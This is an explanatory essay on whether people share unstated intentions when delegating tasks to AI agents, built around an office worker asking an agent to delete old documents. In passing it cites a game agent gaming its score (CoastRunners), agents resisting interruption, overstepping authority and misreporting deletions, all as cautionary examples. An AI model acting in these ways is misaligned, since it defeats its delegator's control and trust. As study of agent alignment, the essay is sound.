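# Whether people share universal intentions when they delegate tasks, and how to test it

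## What a person intends when handing over a task

Delegating a task means getting another person or a machine to carry it out. People have always delegated to secretaries, builders and lawyers, and they now also delegate to AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting files, sending messages and buying things, where a chatbot would only reply in words. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and they include clear specifications as part of it. In everyday use, the specification is often a single sentence. It states part of what the delegator, the person handing over the task, wants, and the agent has to work out the rest. The problem of universal intentions is whether some of what the delegator leaves unstated is the same for everybody.

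Suppose an office worker tells an agent with access to her computer to "delete old documents to free up space". She has not said whether a document's age depends on when she wrote it, when she last opened it, or whether a newer version exists. Nor has she said how much space she needs, so the agent doesn't know when to stop. It could move files to the recycle bin, erase them permanently, or compress them and delete nothing. She also hasn't mentioned what the agent should not do along the way, such as emptying a folder she shares with colleagues, wiping the backups because they are old and large, or giving itself administrator rights to reach locked files. And she may want a list of files before the agent starts, a list after it finishes, or no report at all.

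Writing down everything a person intends when they ask for files to be deleted would take longer than deleting the files. It is also not obvious which unstated intentions matter. *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment* (Goyal, Chang and Terry, 2024) starts from the observation that the people who build and use agents do not know what a person and an agent must settle before work begins.

An unstated intention is anything the delegator wants from the task, or from the way the agent does it, but does not say. A limit is an unstated intention that rules out some way of doing the task. Some limits concern side effects, which are changes the agent makes that are not part of the requested result, such as losing a colleague's file. Others concern the scope of authority, which is the range of actions the delegator has explicitly or implicitly permitted. For example, permission to delete documents does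 not obviously include permission to change who can open them.

### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

Saying that an agent should do "what she wants" can mean several different things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes them, and the office worker's request shows how much they can differ.

An agent that followed only her instruction would pick some test of age and delete every document that met it, including her will. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites a real case from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He reports that technical researchers largely agree that they do not want this kind of literalism.

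An agent that followed her intention would do what she meant by the words. Gabriel writes that in mundane tasks such an agent "would know not to destroy property or human life". He makes the remark in passing and offers no evidence for it, and most readers will accept it without any. But it is a claim about what people intend when they hand over mundane tasks, which is very nearly the claim at issue. Gabriel also thinks that an agent may need to understand culture, institutions and practices before it can tell what a person's words imply. This is a little hard to reconcile with his first remark, because if implied meaning depends on culture, it may also vary with culture.

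Her preferences are a separate matter. In one version of the idea, the agent infers them from what she has done with documents in the past. If she has never deleted one, she might be careful, lazy or unaware of how to do it. Gabriel notes that any observed behaviour is consistent with a large set of underlying goals. Behaviour also gives little evidence about situations that rarely arise. This gap is especially serious for limits, since most people have never seen an assistant wipe their backups and so have never had the chance to show how they feel about it. In a second version, her preferences are what she would want if she were rational and well informed. If she knew that the tax office might ask for the 2021 receipts, she would want to keep them, whatever she intended when she typed the request.

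Interests are what is objectively good for her. Losing her letters from a former husband might be good for her, but she has not asked the agent to get rid of them. Values concern what the agent morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. Suppose the old documents are evidence in a harassment complaint against her and she wants them deleted for that reason. An agent that followed her intention would delete them, though almost anyone's values would require it to refuse. Gabriel concludes from such cases, where the intention is harmful or misinformed, that designers may have reason to limit the role of intentions, however good an agent becomes at following them.

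Intentions also differ from preferences in that they involve commitment, which matters for testing what people intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intention is not merely predominant desire. Someone can prefer a tidy archive for twenty years without ever intending to tidy it. The same entry gives the example of a person who intends not to be hit by a car while walking home. This intention to avoid something limits an action done for some other purpose. It rules out certain ways of performing that action, and hardly anyone would think to mention it.

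### How hearers recover what speakers mean

People routinely understand unstated intentions, mostly without noticing. For example, a person who hears "Could you close the door?" understands it as a request and doesn't just answer "yes" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). The philosopher of language Paul Grice gave the standard account of how this works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975).

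Grice starts from the idea that conversation is usually cooperative. Speakers contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage, and hearers count on them to do so. He called this the Cooperative Principle and set out more specific maxims, under which speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark would seem to break a maxim without some further assumption, the hearer looks for that assumption. For example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell. The passer-by knows that the driver can work this out and does nothing to stop him thinking it. The passer-by has therefore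 conveyed that the garage may well be open, without saying so. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an *implicature*.

The office worker's request can be analysed in the same way. She gave a reason, "to free up space", which would add nothing if deleting any old documents would do. She must therefore want the agent to delete files that take up a lot of space, and deleting forty short letters would not help. On most computers a file in the recycle bin still takes up disk space, so her reason also suggests that she wants the bin emptied. A cautious agent would leave the files there in case of mistakes, so two things she plausibly wants, more space and the chance to recover files, already conflict. She can also cancel the suggestion that the bin should be emptied by adding "but leave them in the bin for now", and Grice treats this kind of cancellability as one of the marks of an implicature.

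Grice's account can't always recover what she leaves unsaid. It requires that the hearer be able to work out the implicature by reasoning from the words, the context and background knowledge that both parties have and know they share. An agent often lacks that shared background. Even complete reasoning may not lead to a single answer. Grice imagines someone saying of a friend who works in a bank that he hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker plainly means something more, but it could be that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. When the list of possible explanations is open, Grice accepts that what the speaker implied is itself indeterminate. "Old" may be like this, since the agent can be sure that she has some standard of age in mind and still not know which.

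Limits pose a further difficulty. A speaker implies only what she is at least willing to let the hearer conclude from her saying what she said. If the office worker never thought of the shared folder, it is a stretch to claim that she implied anything about it. Some of Grice's less famous remarks fit this case better. He noticed that the expectations behind his maxims also apply to practical help, even when nobody is talking. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six; if I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt. These expectations grow stronger and more specific once you have started helping. "Neither more nor less than is required" is a fair first statement of what an agent should do with a hard disk, and this standard depends on the activity of helping more than on any particular sentence.

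Grice also asked why people can rely on such expectations. One answer, which he called dull, is that people do behave in these ways because they learned to as children. He wanted to show that anyone who cares about the goals of communication has reason to follow the practice, but he admitted that he was not certain he could. The two answers lead to different predictions about delegation. Habits learned in childhood might vary with upbringing, whereas reasons that come with wanting help would apply much more widely.

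### Intentions as unfinished plans

In Grice's account, the hearer recovers something the speaker already has in mind, but people who delegate a task often have not fully formed their intention. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of plans that are typically partial. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of a person who decides to pick up a book at a bookshop but leaves for later which route to take and which credit card to use. Putting off such decisions is reasonable because deliberation takes time, the world changes meanwhile, and a detailed plan for the distant future is mostly wasted effort.

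As a person fills in a plan, it must become detailed enough in time for them to carry it out, and its parts must be consistent with one another, with the person's beliefs and with their other plans. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, illustrates both requirements with his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon. He therefore rules it out before comparing prices or speeds, and weighs only the taxi against the bus. Bratman describes existing plans as a filter on the options a person considers.

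Delegation divides this arrangement between two parties. The office worker has chosen the end and the agent works out the means, but the filter stays in her head. If she has an audit in March, her plan to get through it already rules out deleting last year's invoices. She may never have connected the two, and the agent probably doesn't know about the audit.

She has a definite view on some points she did not mention (by "old" she means before 2020). On others she has no view, and would have to stop and think if the agent asked. Those who hold that intentions differ from person to person emphasize these undecided points, since people cannot share an intention that nobody has formed. Bratman's filter weakens this argument somewhat, because her other commitments can exclude certain answers even on a matter she has not decided. But the argument keeps some force, because the invoices are safe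 on account of her audit, which the man at the next desk does not have. The filter can set limits common to everyone only if it draws on plans that everyone has.

A test that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helps show where the delegator's intention stops. On her view, an action is intentional when the question "why?" applies to it and the person can answer without observing what they did. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, imagine a man who has an AI tool draw the arm of a robot he is sketching. If asked why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the tool rendered it like that. The office worker can explain why documents disappeared from her disk, but she may not be able to say why the 2019 lease was among them.

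### Doing what someone says and doing what they mean

Of the meanings researchers give to "alignment", *intent alignment* is the closest to delegation. An AI system is aligned in this sense when it tries to do what its operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the system's aim, not its competence. An agent that deletes the lease because it mistakenly believes the office worker wanted it gone has made an error but is still aligned. It would not be aligned if it understood that she would want to keep the lease and deleted it anyway because the file was old enough to qualify. The definition also covers deciding when to interrupt her with a question, since she has wishes about that too. Both "tries" and "wants" are imprecise here, and the dispute about universal intentions depends on what "wants" means.

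Shah (2018), in a short note titled *Do what we mean vs. do what we say*, explains the danger of literalism the same way. A very capable system given an explicit goal might understand exactly what people want and still cause a catastrophe, because it is optimising the stated goal instead. The alternative he discusses, Inverse Reward Design, has the system treat the goal a person wrote down as evidence about the goal they really have. The agent would then use the seven words about old documents to infer a range of things the office worker might want. Shah first proposed defining "doing what we mean" as pursuing a goal nobody has stated. He later called this definition flawed, since everything depends on how the hidden goal relates to what the system can observe.

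Shah also saw that inference can have arbitrarily bad results if the true goal depends on something the system never considers. If an agent has no idea that a file might belong to someone else, reasoning harder about the word "old" won't give it that idea. He therefore suggested keeping a layer that does what people say, so that the system shuts down when asked, even if it is sure the request is a mistake.

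In the discussion below the note, he gave the example of someone who asks him to protect nature. He would understand this person to want him to take steps now, do nothing drastic that conflicts with the other things they care about, and defer to them if they change their mind. The last two parts have nothing to do with nature and could be attached unchanged to the request about the documents, or to almost any other request.

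### The question

That last observation is the starting point for the universalist idea. It raises the question of whether all, or nearly all, delegators share some unstated intentions, whatever the task. If they do, a designer could build this shared core into every agent as defaults, to be followed when the delegator has said nothing on the point. The question is hard because the core has to hold for every task. The office worker has asked for destruction, so "do not destroy anything" cannot belong to it. "Do not destroy anything that the task does not call for destroying" might, but then someone has to say what the task calls for.

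Whether all people share moral values does not settle whether they share intentions when they delegate, or vice versa. A fraudster who has an agent shred his incriminating accounts still does not want it to shred his holiday photographs, and an honest neighbour who disagrees with him about fraud would agree about the photographs. Two colleagues with the same moral outlook can differ over whether an agent may empty the recycle bin without asking. Gabriel treats wide variation in moral belief as permanent and looks for principles that people could accept despite it. People with such varied beliefs could still share a core of intentions, because many limits on an agent protect whatever the delegator cares about, and people can want those limits without agreeing on what is worth caring about.

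Universalists hold that all people share some intentions when they delegate a task, including at least that the agent should not destroy things needlessly or exceed the authority it was given. Their opponents hold that what people leave unsaid varies with the person, the task and the culture, so any list of common intentions will be either false or too vague to guide an agent. Others think designers don't need to settle this question, because an agent could take its limits from another source, such as what the law expects of a reasonable person.

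## The case that everyone shares a core of intentions

Three considerations support the idea that people share a core of intentions. Requests between strangers mostly succeed, people want to avoid the same accidents in very different jobs, and keeping one's options open is useful for almost any goal. Only the third is backed by a proof, which establishes less than it seems to.

### Why requests work at all

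The universalist argues that, between strangers, much of the shared background that Grice's hearer relies on must consist of things that nearly everybody wants. Suppose a hotel guest asks a porter she has never met to take her suitcase to her room. She doesn't tell him not to open it or leave it in the rain, and he does neither. If every porter filled the gaps in a request in his own way, she would have to list everything he shouldn't do or carry the suitcase herself, and hardly anyone would delegate small tasks.

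In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, shows how much a stated wish can leave out. He imagines a man in a wheelchair who cannot reach his mother inside a burning building. The man has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified result comes about. It doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of his mother and specifies that she should get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He would also have to rule out the walls crumbling, which would leave the building with no boundaries, and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky sees no end to such patches and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

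This story gives universalists some support. Yudkowsky doesn't need to explain why the explosion or the broken neck is a bad result, because he can count on every reader to see it. On his account, people leave some limits unstated because everyone shares them. A person who hears the cry for help might pretend not to notice, but wouldn't think of blowing up the building, since people don't even consider plans they would rate as terrible.

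In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says his essay is about the complexity of human values, meaning roughly how long a description would have to be to capture all the judgments a person would make. He did not write it to show that people agree, and he reports no survey of readers. People could still agree widely on values that take a long description, just as most English speakers follow most of a grammar that fills a thick book. But readers would probably split on some of the essay's questions. Yudkowsky thinks it clearly right to save the mother at the cost of the family dog. He then asks about saving her at the cost of a convicted murderer's life or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it matters that she has a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway. Agreement is close to complete on the explosion and seems to weaken as the things at stake become more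 comparable.

Another weakness of the argument from communication is that speakers and hearers only have to match each other for requests to work, and a local convention can achieve that. Drivers avoid collisions by all keeping left in some countries and all keeping right in others. The porter may leave the suitcase shut because of his training or because he fears for his job. Successful requests therefore show that people who deal with one another fill many gaps in the same way, but only cross-cultural studies of requests can show how far this similarity extends.

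### The same accidents in different jobs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose designer rewards it for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase of water in its path because the reward covers only the box. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggest that the designer should have asked for something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment."

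That wording treats the constraints as separate from the task, so they could stay the same when the task changes. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, and a factory robot should avoid knocking over similar objects. Side effects may therefore be more similar across tasks than goals are. If so, a designer could train one component to handle side effects and another to pursue the goal, then reuse the first in other robots.

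They proposed this but did not test it experimentally. They also noted that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, so what carries over from task to task cannot simply be a rule against changing things. The argument concerns different tasks, but a universal core also has to hold for different people. One householder might impose the same limits on the painter, the cleaner and the removal men, while the family next door imposes another set on all three.

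The state of people's homes may be evidence of what those particular people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually been living and working in a place before a robot arrives, so the place already reflects what they want. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. She has been walking through that room, and if she didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have broken this one by now. The robot can therefore infer that she does mind.

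Their algorithm turns this inference into a calculation. The robot considers different preferences that Alice might have, written as weights $\theta$ on features such as the number of broken vases. For each set of weights it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the room as it now stands, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

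It then chooses the weights that make the room's current state most likely and combines them with the instruction. The calculation assumes that Alice usually takes the better of two actions but chooses almost at random when they are almost equally good.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds. The robot walked round the vase and kept off the track of a toy train. In another world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it fetched the other battery. Two simpler methods that penalised change failed there when the instruction didn't mention the train, because they counted using the battery as damage. The new method failed when the robot was given Alice's starting point and it was a corner from which no sensible route would take her past the vase. The robot then learned nothing from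 the vase being intact, and broke it. It avoided the vase when her starting point was uncertain.

The documents on the office worker's computer are like that distant vase. Her letters from 2009 are still there because nothing in her ordinary work would have deleted them. She may treasure them or have forgotten they exist. The method works better when people have passed up something convenient. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet that people could have crossed instead of taking a paved path, but evidently chose not to. A later extension to simulated robot bodies, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), recovered fairly good performance from a few observed states, but it too treats such evidence as only a partial substitute for a stated reward.

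In the 2019 paper, Shah and colleagues suggest that future work could divide what the robot infers into the task Alice happened to be doing and a "frame", the conditions that should hold whatever the task. One way to separate the two would be to treat the environment as the work of several people with different goals. The frame would be whatever those people had in common. For universalists this is the paper's most interesting idea, because it is close to their hypothesis in a form a computer could test. The people would have to come from separate households, though, since people who share a kitchen learn one another's rules.

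### Options are useful whatever the aim

The argument from usefulness assumes only that the delegator will have choices to make after the agent has finished. It doesn't depend on how people interpret requests or what they leave lying around.

Suppose that she will pick one option from a set $A$, and that $u(x)$ is how much option $x$ is worth to her. If she picks the best one, the whole set is worth as much as its best member:

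$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A} u(x)$$

Now the agent removes some of the options, leaving a smaller set $B$. The best option in $B$ was already available to her in $A$, so the removal cannot make her better off, and $U(B) \le U(A)$. She loses nothing if her best option, or one equally good, remains. Otherwise she loses the difference in value between her best option in $A$ and the best one left in $B$. This holds whatever $u$ measures, so it applies equally to the fraudster and his honest neighbour.

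People often don't know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets and may strictly prefer two sets together to either one alone. He showed that they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Sadowski writes the value of a set in this model as

$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \mu(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

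where $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have and $\mu(s)$ is its probability. Removing an option cannot raise the maximum for any taste, so it cannot raise the sum.

Suppose the office worker is getting a smaller laptop in the spring, with room for either her photographs or her tax receipts. The photographs are worth 20 to her. The receipts are worth 100 if the tax office asks for them, which has a probability of one in ten, and nothing otherwise. An agent that deletes the receipts now leaves her with a value of 20, and one that deletes the photographs leaves her with an expected value of 10. If the agent keeps both until spring, she can choose after she learns whether the tax office wants the receipts, which has an expected value of $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$. Delaying the choice therefore adds 8 to the better of the two immediate options.

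The delegator's options also include telling the agent to stop or to put something back. An agent that makes itself hard to interrupt removes these options, and the same derivation shows that this cannot benefit a delegator who would have used them well. Spending her money or giving away her access rights also reduces what she can do next. The argument therefore supports limits on taking resources and resisting correction, as well as on destruction, for almost any task.

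Some researchers want to build AI systems around this idea. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that a system should protect people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system would not try to learn their actual goals, which change and which no one can identify for certain from behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations, so that more power for one person does not simply make up for less power for another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that keep that person's options open.

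Options that are useful to the delegator may be bad for other people. *Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that empowering users can help one of them plan an attack, and that users' interests can conflict. These problems limit the argument as a guide to how an agent should behave, but they weaken the claim about intentions much less, since the attacker also wants to keep his options.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that designers must make preserving human agency a separate and primary goal. By agency they mean having future options that lead to well-being, preferably many. They expect the reply that every request already implies preserving agency, so that someone who asks a system to clean a room also means that it should not strip people of their control over the world. This reply is almost exactly the universalist position, and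 they reject it as a basis for safety because a system can change what people intend and people are bad at noticing when they lose control.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation in which a person chooses repeatedly among four actions that yield the same average reward. When the person's valuations drifted at random, all four stayed in use. They then added an adviser that recommended the action it predicted the person would value most, and each recommendation slightly raised the value of that action. This push was one two-hundredth the size of the random drift, but over 10,000 steps the other three actions fell out of use. The result depends heavily on the set-up, since a small push that keeps favouring the same action tends to outweigh larger ones that cancel out. It still shows why the argument from usefulness cannot by itself establish what people intend. The office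 worker may benefit from keeping her options open even if she never intended to, or no longer does.

### Agreement on direction, not on weight

The derivation leaves out what the delegator gets in return for the options she loses. Suppose an agent can finish a job an hour sooner by permanently deleting some files, and an hour is worth 10 to each of three delegators. The first has no use for the files, the second would lose options worth 5, and the third would lose options worth 100. None of them thinks losing options is a gain in itself. But the first two want the deletion because they would come out ahead by 10 and 5, while the third does not because she would be worse off by 90.

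The argument from usefulness therefore leads people to agree that losing options is bad, but not on how bad it is. In a survey, all three of these people would say that an agent should avoid needless losses. A majority would also say that the agent should have deleted the files, and an agent that followed the majority would seriously harm the third person.

The flexibility motive alone cannot determine the weights. According to *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), it ranks a set above the sets it contains but doesn't rank two sets when neither contains the other, so it cannot compare keeping the receipts with keeping the photographs. The complete ranking closest to the motive just counts the items, which would make a will and a duplicate lunch menu equally important. Empowerment, a more refined measure from information theory, captures how precisely an agent's actions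 control what happens next. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that can cut the power to a million houses scores only one bit, because it has two positions. Mitelut and colleagues propose a formula with a separate penalty factor for each goal that becomes less valuable or harder to reach. Their derivation leaves the sizes of these factors unspecified, and different people would set them differently.

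Agreement on direction can still support a procedure, even when it cannot settle the outcome. Suppose the agent asks before deleting, the delegator answers correctly, and the exchange takes one minute of her time, worth about 0.2.

| Value of the lost options | Delete without asking | Never delete | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 | +9.8 |
| 5 | +5 | 0 | +4.8 |
| 100 | −90 | 0 | −0.2 |

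All three delegators rank being asked as their second choice, and an agent that cannot tell which of them it is working for does best on average by asking. This makes "take no irreversible step without consent" a better candidate for the shared core than "take no irreversible step", which two of the three would resent. But the advantage shrinks with every question, and by the sixtieth the agent has used up the hour it was trying to save.

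### When people want fewer options

The derivation assumed that the delegator will choose the best option and that having the others costs her nothing. Neither is always true. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch and knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Their formula for the value of a set is

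$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

where $u$ is her considered ranking and $v$ is the pull of temptation.

Suppose the office worker has a game on her laptop. By her own considered ranking, an afternoon of work is worth 5 and an afternoon of play is worth 1. The pull of work is 0 and the pull of the game is 3. With only work available, the afternoon is worth 5. With both available, she works but has to resist the game all afternoon, so the afternoon is worth $5 - 3 = 2$. An agent that permanently deletes the game makes her better off by 3, even though she wasn't going to play it. If the pull of the game were 6, she would give in, and the afternoon would be worth only 1.

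Economists have looked for this kind of self-binding in practice. The lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* list "Tying Odysseus to the Mast", a field study of a savings product in the Philippines that lets customers commit themselves. Odysseus is a particularly difficult example for the universalist because he delegated to his crew without wanting them to remain under his control. He told them to tie him up and to ignore any later order to release him.

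Universalists can fairly reply that people who want to lose an option usually have to say so, because nobody would guess it. Odysseus gave his order explicitly, and the office worker who wants the game gone will ask for it to be deleted. A default of protecting options allows for explicit requests like these, so these cases don't count against it.

The effort of choosing is a harder exception, because people often delegate to avoid deciding and seldom say so. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) discusses choice overload, the tendency to avoid or put off a choice as the number of options grows, which may depend on whether one option is plainly the best. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) replaces Kreps's assumption with a weaker one. In its model, adding an option is certain to do no harm if, however things turn out, an existing option would be at least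 as good. An option that would sometimes beat all the others can make a set worse, because it raises the standard against which the person judges her choice. An agent that saves every document and gives the office worker four hundred to review has protected her options, though she may well wish it hadn't.

### A candidate core

Taken together, the arguments suggest six unstated intentions that all or nearly all delegators might have.

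- The agent should limit its side effects. When it deletes old documents, it leaves alone the shared folder and anything else that the task doesn't require it to change. The argument from transfer supports this most directly.
- It should take no irreversible step without consent. It can move files to an archive on its own initiative but should check before erasing them.
- It should keep confidential what it learns on the way. Disclosure is irreversible, since a colleague who has read the office worker's medical letters cannot unread them, so usefulness gives some support here too.
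- It should report truthfully what it did. She cannot restore a lost file if the agent tells her that nothing is missing, although there are delegators who would rather not know how the agent reached a result.
- It should stay within its authority. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged how much work an AI should carry out separately from who should make the important decisions, which suggests that handing over the work does not automatically hand over the decisions.
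- It should remain stoppable, even if it is sure that the delegator is making a mistake.

Several of these intentions already appear in designers' criteria for agents. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that support a person over a long period, would assess whether an agent oversteps its authority, hides uncertainty or makes its errors hard to contest, and whether the user can pause or undo what it does. These criteria are only weak evidence that delegators everywhere have the same intentions, because researchers chose them.

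The six can also overlap or conflict in a single request. Emptying the recycle bin would serve the office worker's stated reason, but it is irreversible. Two colleagues might agree that an agent should take no irreversible step without consent, yet disagree about whether she gave it. One might say she consented when she gave her reason, and the other that she agreed only to the deletion of old documents.

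## The case that intentions differ from person to person

Critics of universal intentions often start by arguing that if the office worker never thought about the recycle bin, there may be no fact about whether she wanted it emptied. The two colleagues who disagree about whether she consented both assume that there is one. Critics also argue that what a request implies depends on the situation, that the intentions people seem to share amount to a few vague words, and that people with different values want different things.

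### Preferences made on the spot

Bratman's account of partial plans allows for points that a delegator hasn't decided. Some psychologists go further and doubt that she has a settled preference about those points. In *The Construction of Preference*, a review article, Slovic argues from research on choice that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking affects the result.

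Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the experiments in the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Players used 25-cent chips and chose between two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Players then named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the riskier one.

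Call the safer bet $H$, the riskier bet $L$, and their prices $C_H$ and $C_L$. If a price states what a bet is worth to the player, he is indifferent between the bet and the price, and his answers go round in a circle:

$$C_H \sim H \succ L \sim C_L \succ C_H$$

Here $\sim$ means that he is indifferent, and $\succ$ means that he prefers the option on the left. In a later experiment, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of such reversals came from preferences that really were circular, while the other 90% came from the change of question. People seem to attend to the sums of money when they name a price and to the odds when they choose.

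The effect also appears outside gambling. When researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

A shared core of intentions is hard to find by asking people about it, because their answers may depend on the question. An office worker who is asked whether an agent may permanently erase files will probably think of what she might lose, but if she is asked how many minutes she would spend to prevent it, she will think of her afternoon. Simon et al. (2008) suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions, so her answer may not predict what she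 would want a month later. If a survey asks everyone the same question in the same way, the question itself might produce the agreement it finds.

The first part of the reply is that the psychologists' claim is limited. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Preference reversals disappeared in experimental markets where people faced the same choice repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. In a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise claim only that people often construct preferences. And the circle above is a contradiction only if everyone prefers more money to less, which the experimenters assume. Their players already liked money and only had to work out how to trade it off against risk.

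*Values and preferences*, a review article on what "constructed" means, points out that preferences are always constructed if the word means sensitive to context. But different people can construct the same preference. If someone asked a thousand office workers whether an agent deleting old documents may also wipe the backups, nearly all of them might come up with the same "no" on the spot. A designer could use that answer. The universalist would still have to concede that these people share a reaction to a question, not an intention they had when they gave the instruction.

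### Water in the eggplant

Even a definite intention may apply only to the situation the delegator is in. The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores illustrated this with an exchange that David Chapman retells in *purpose of meaning*, on his site Meaningness. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and her companion says yes. When she can't find it, he explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

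To a thirsty person, this answer is useless and probably a bad joke. But if the person asking is in a biochemistry laboratory and wants to store a reagent that traces of water would spoil, it is a helpful warning. Two people lost in the desert who find an eggplant growing in a broken refrigerator would be delighted by the answer. Chapman believes that nobody could list all the circumstances that might change the right answer.

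Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reached a similar view by watching people struggle with a large photocopier. Its computerised help system was based on the idea that users' actions follow from plans. She argues that the significance of a sentence always depends on circumstances that the speaker points to without describing, as if every remark began with "other things being equal" and ended with "et cetera". On this view, an agent can't apply the same fixed limits to every task, because it needs to know the situation to understand the request. She also thinks people often recognise what they wanted only when they come across it.

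An experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel weakens the universalist's argument from successful requests. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and he answered at random. They still found sensible advice in his answers. When he contradicted himself, they decided that he had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. People can therefore feel understood when nobody has understood them, so a delegator's satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent found out what the delegator wanted.

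If so much depends on context, each limit in the candidate core should fail for some task. The simplest case is "destroy nothing", which a demolition firm can't follow and still do its job. The six candidates from the universalist's list are more careful, but each of them also fails.

| Candidate limit | A case in which it fails | A version that survives the case |
|---|---|---|
| Limit side effects | An engineer has an agent switch off servers at random to find out what else breaks | Limit them unless the task is to produce unplanned effects |
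| Take no irreversible step without consent | A house-sitter finds a burst pipe, can't reach the owner and saws through the panelling | Take none unless waiting would do worse permanent damage |
| Keep confidential what you learn | A carer finds her employer unconscious and tells the ambulance crew what pills he takes | Tell nobody unless the delegator's safety depends on it |
| Report truthfully | A manager orders a security drill and wants the agent to fool her along with her staff | Report truthfully unless she has asked you to deceive her, and then own up after the drill |
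| Stay within your authority | A neighbour who has agreed to water the plants smells gas and turns it off at the mains | Stay within it except in an emergency |
| Remain stoppable | Odysseus tells his crew to ignore his later orders | Obey an order to stop unless the delegator has told you beforehand to ignore it |

These cases show that the limits have exceptions. But most readers will probably see at once why the carer should talk to the ambulance crew, and few owners seem likely to complain about the gas. If the meaning of a request shifted unpredictably with the situation, people ought to disagree about such cases. People may therefore share the exceptions as well as the rule. These reactions are guesses, though, and a few easy cases don't show how people would judge hard ones.

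The computer scientist John McCarthy thought logic might solve the problem raised by the refrigerator question. In *Winograd's vagueness*, a short note on Winograd and Flores's book, McCarthy (1986) admitted that existing formal methods couldn't deal with it. He thought it needed a considerable extension of non-monotonic reasoning, and perhaps a formal treatment of contexts. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. A non-monotonic reasoner draws a conclusion by default and can withdraw it when it learns something new. For example, it would assume that a person asking about water wants a drink, until it noticed the reagent in her hand.

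McCarthy named a line of research without claiming to have a solution, and his approach doesn't answer Chapman's complaint that the exceptions have no end. However, Chapman himself says that in most situations every reasonable observer would agree that the person wants water to drink. Suchman similarly concedes that people in everyday life usually attribute intentions to one another without difficulty. An endless list of exceptions matters less if most errands fall under none of them, although an agent that does a million errands will still meet many exceptions.

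### Words that everyone accepts

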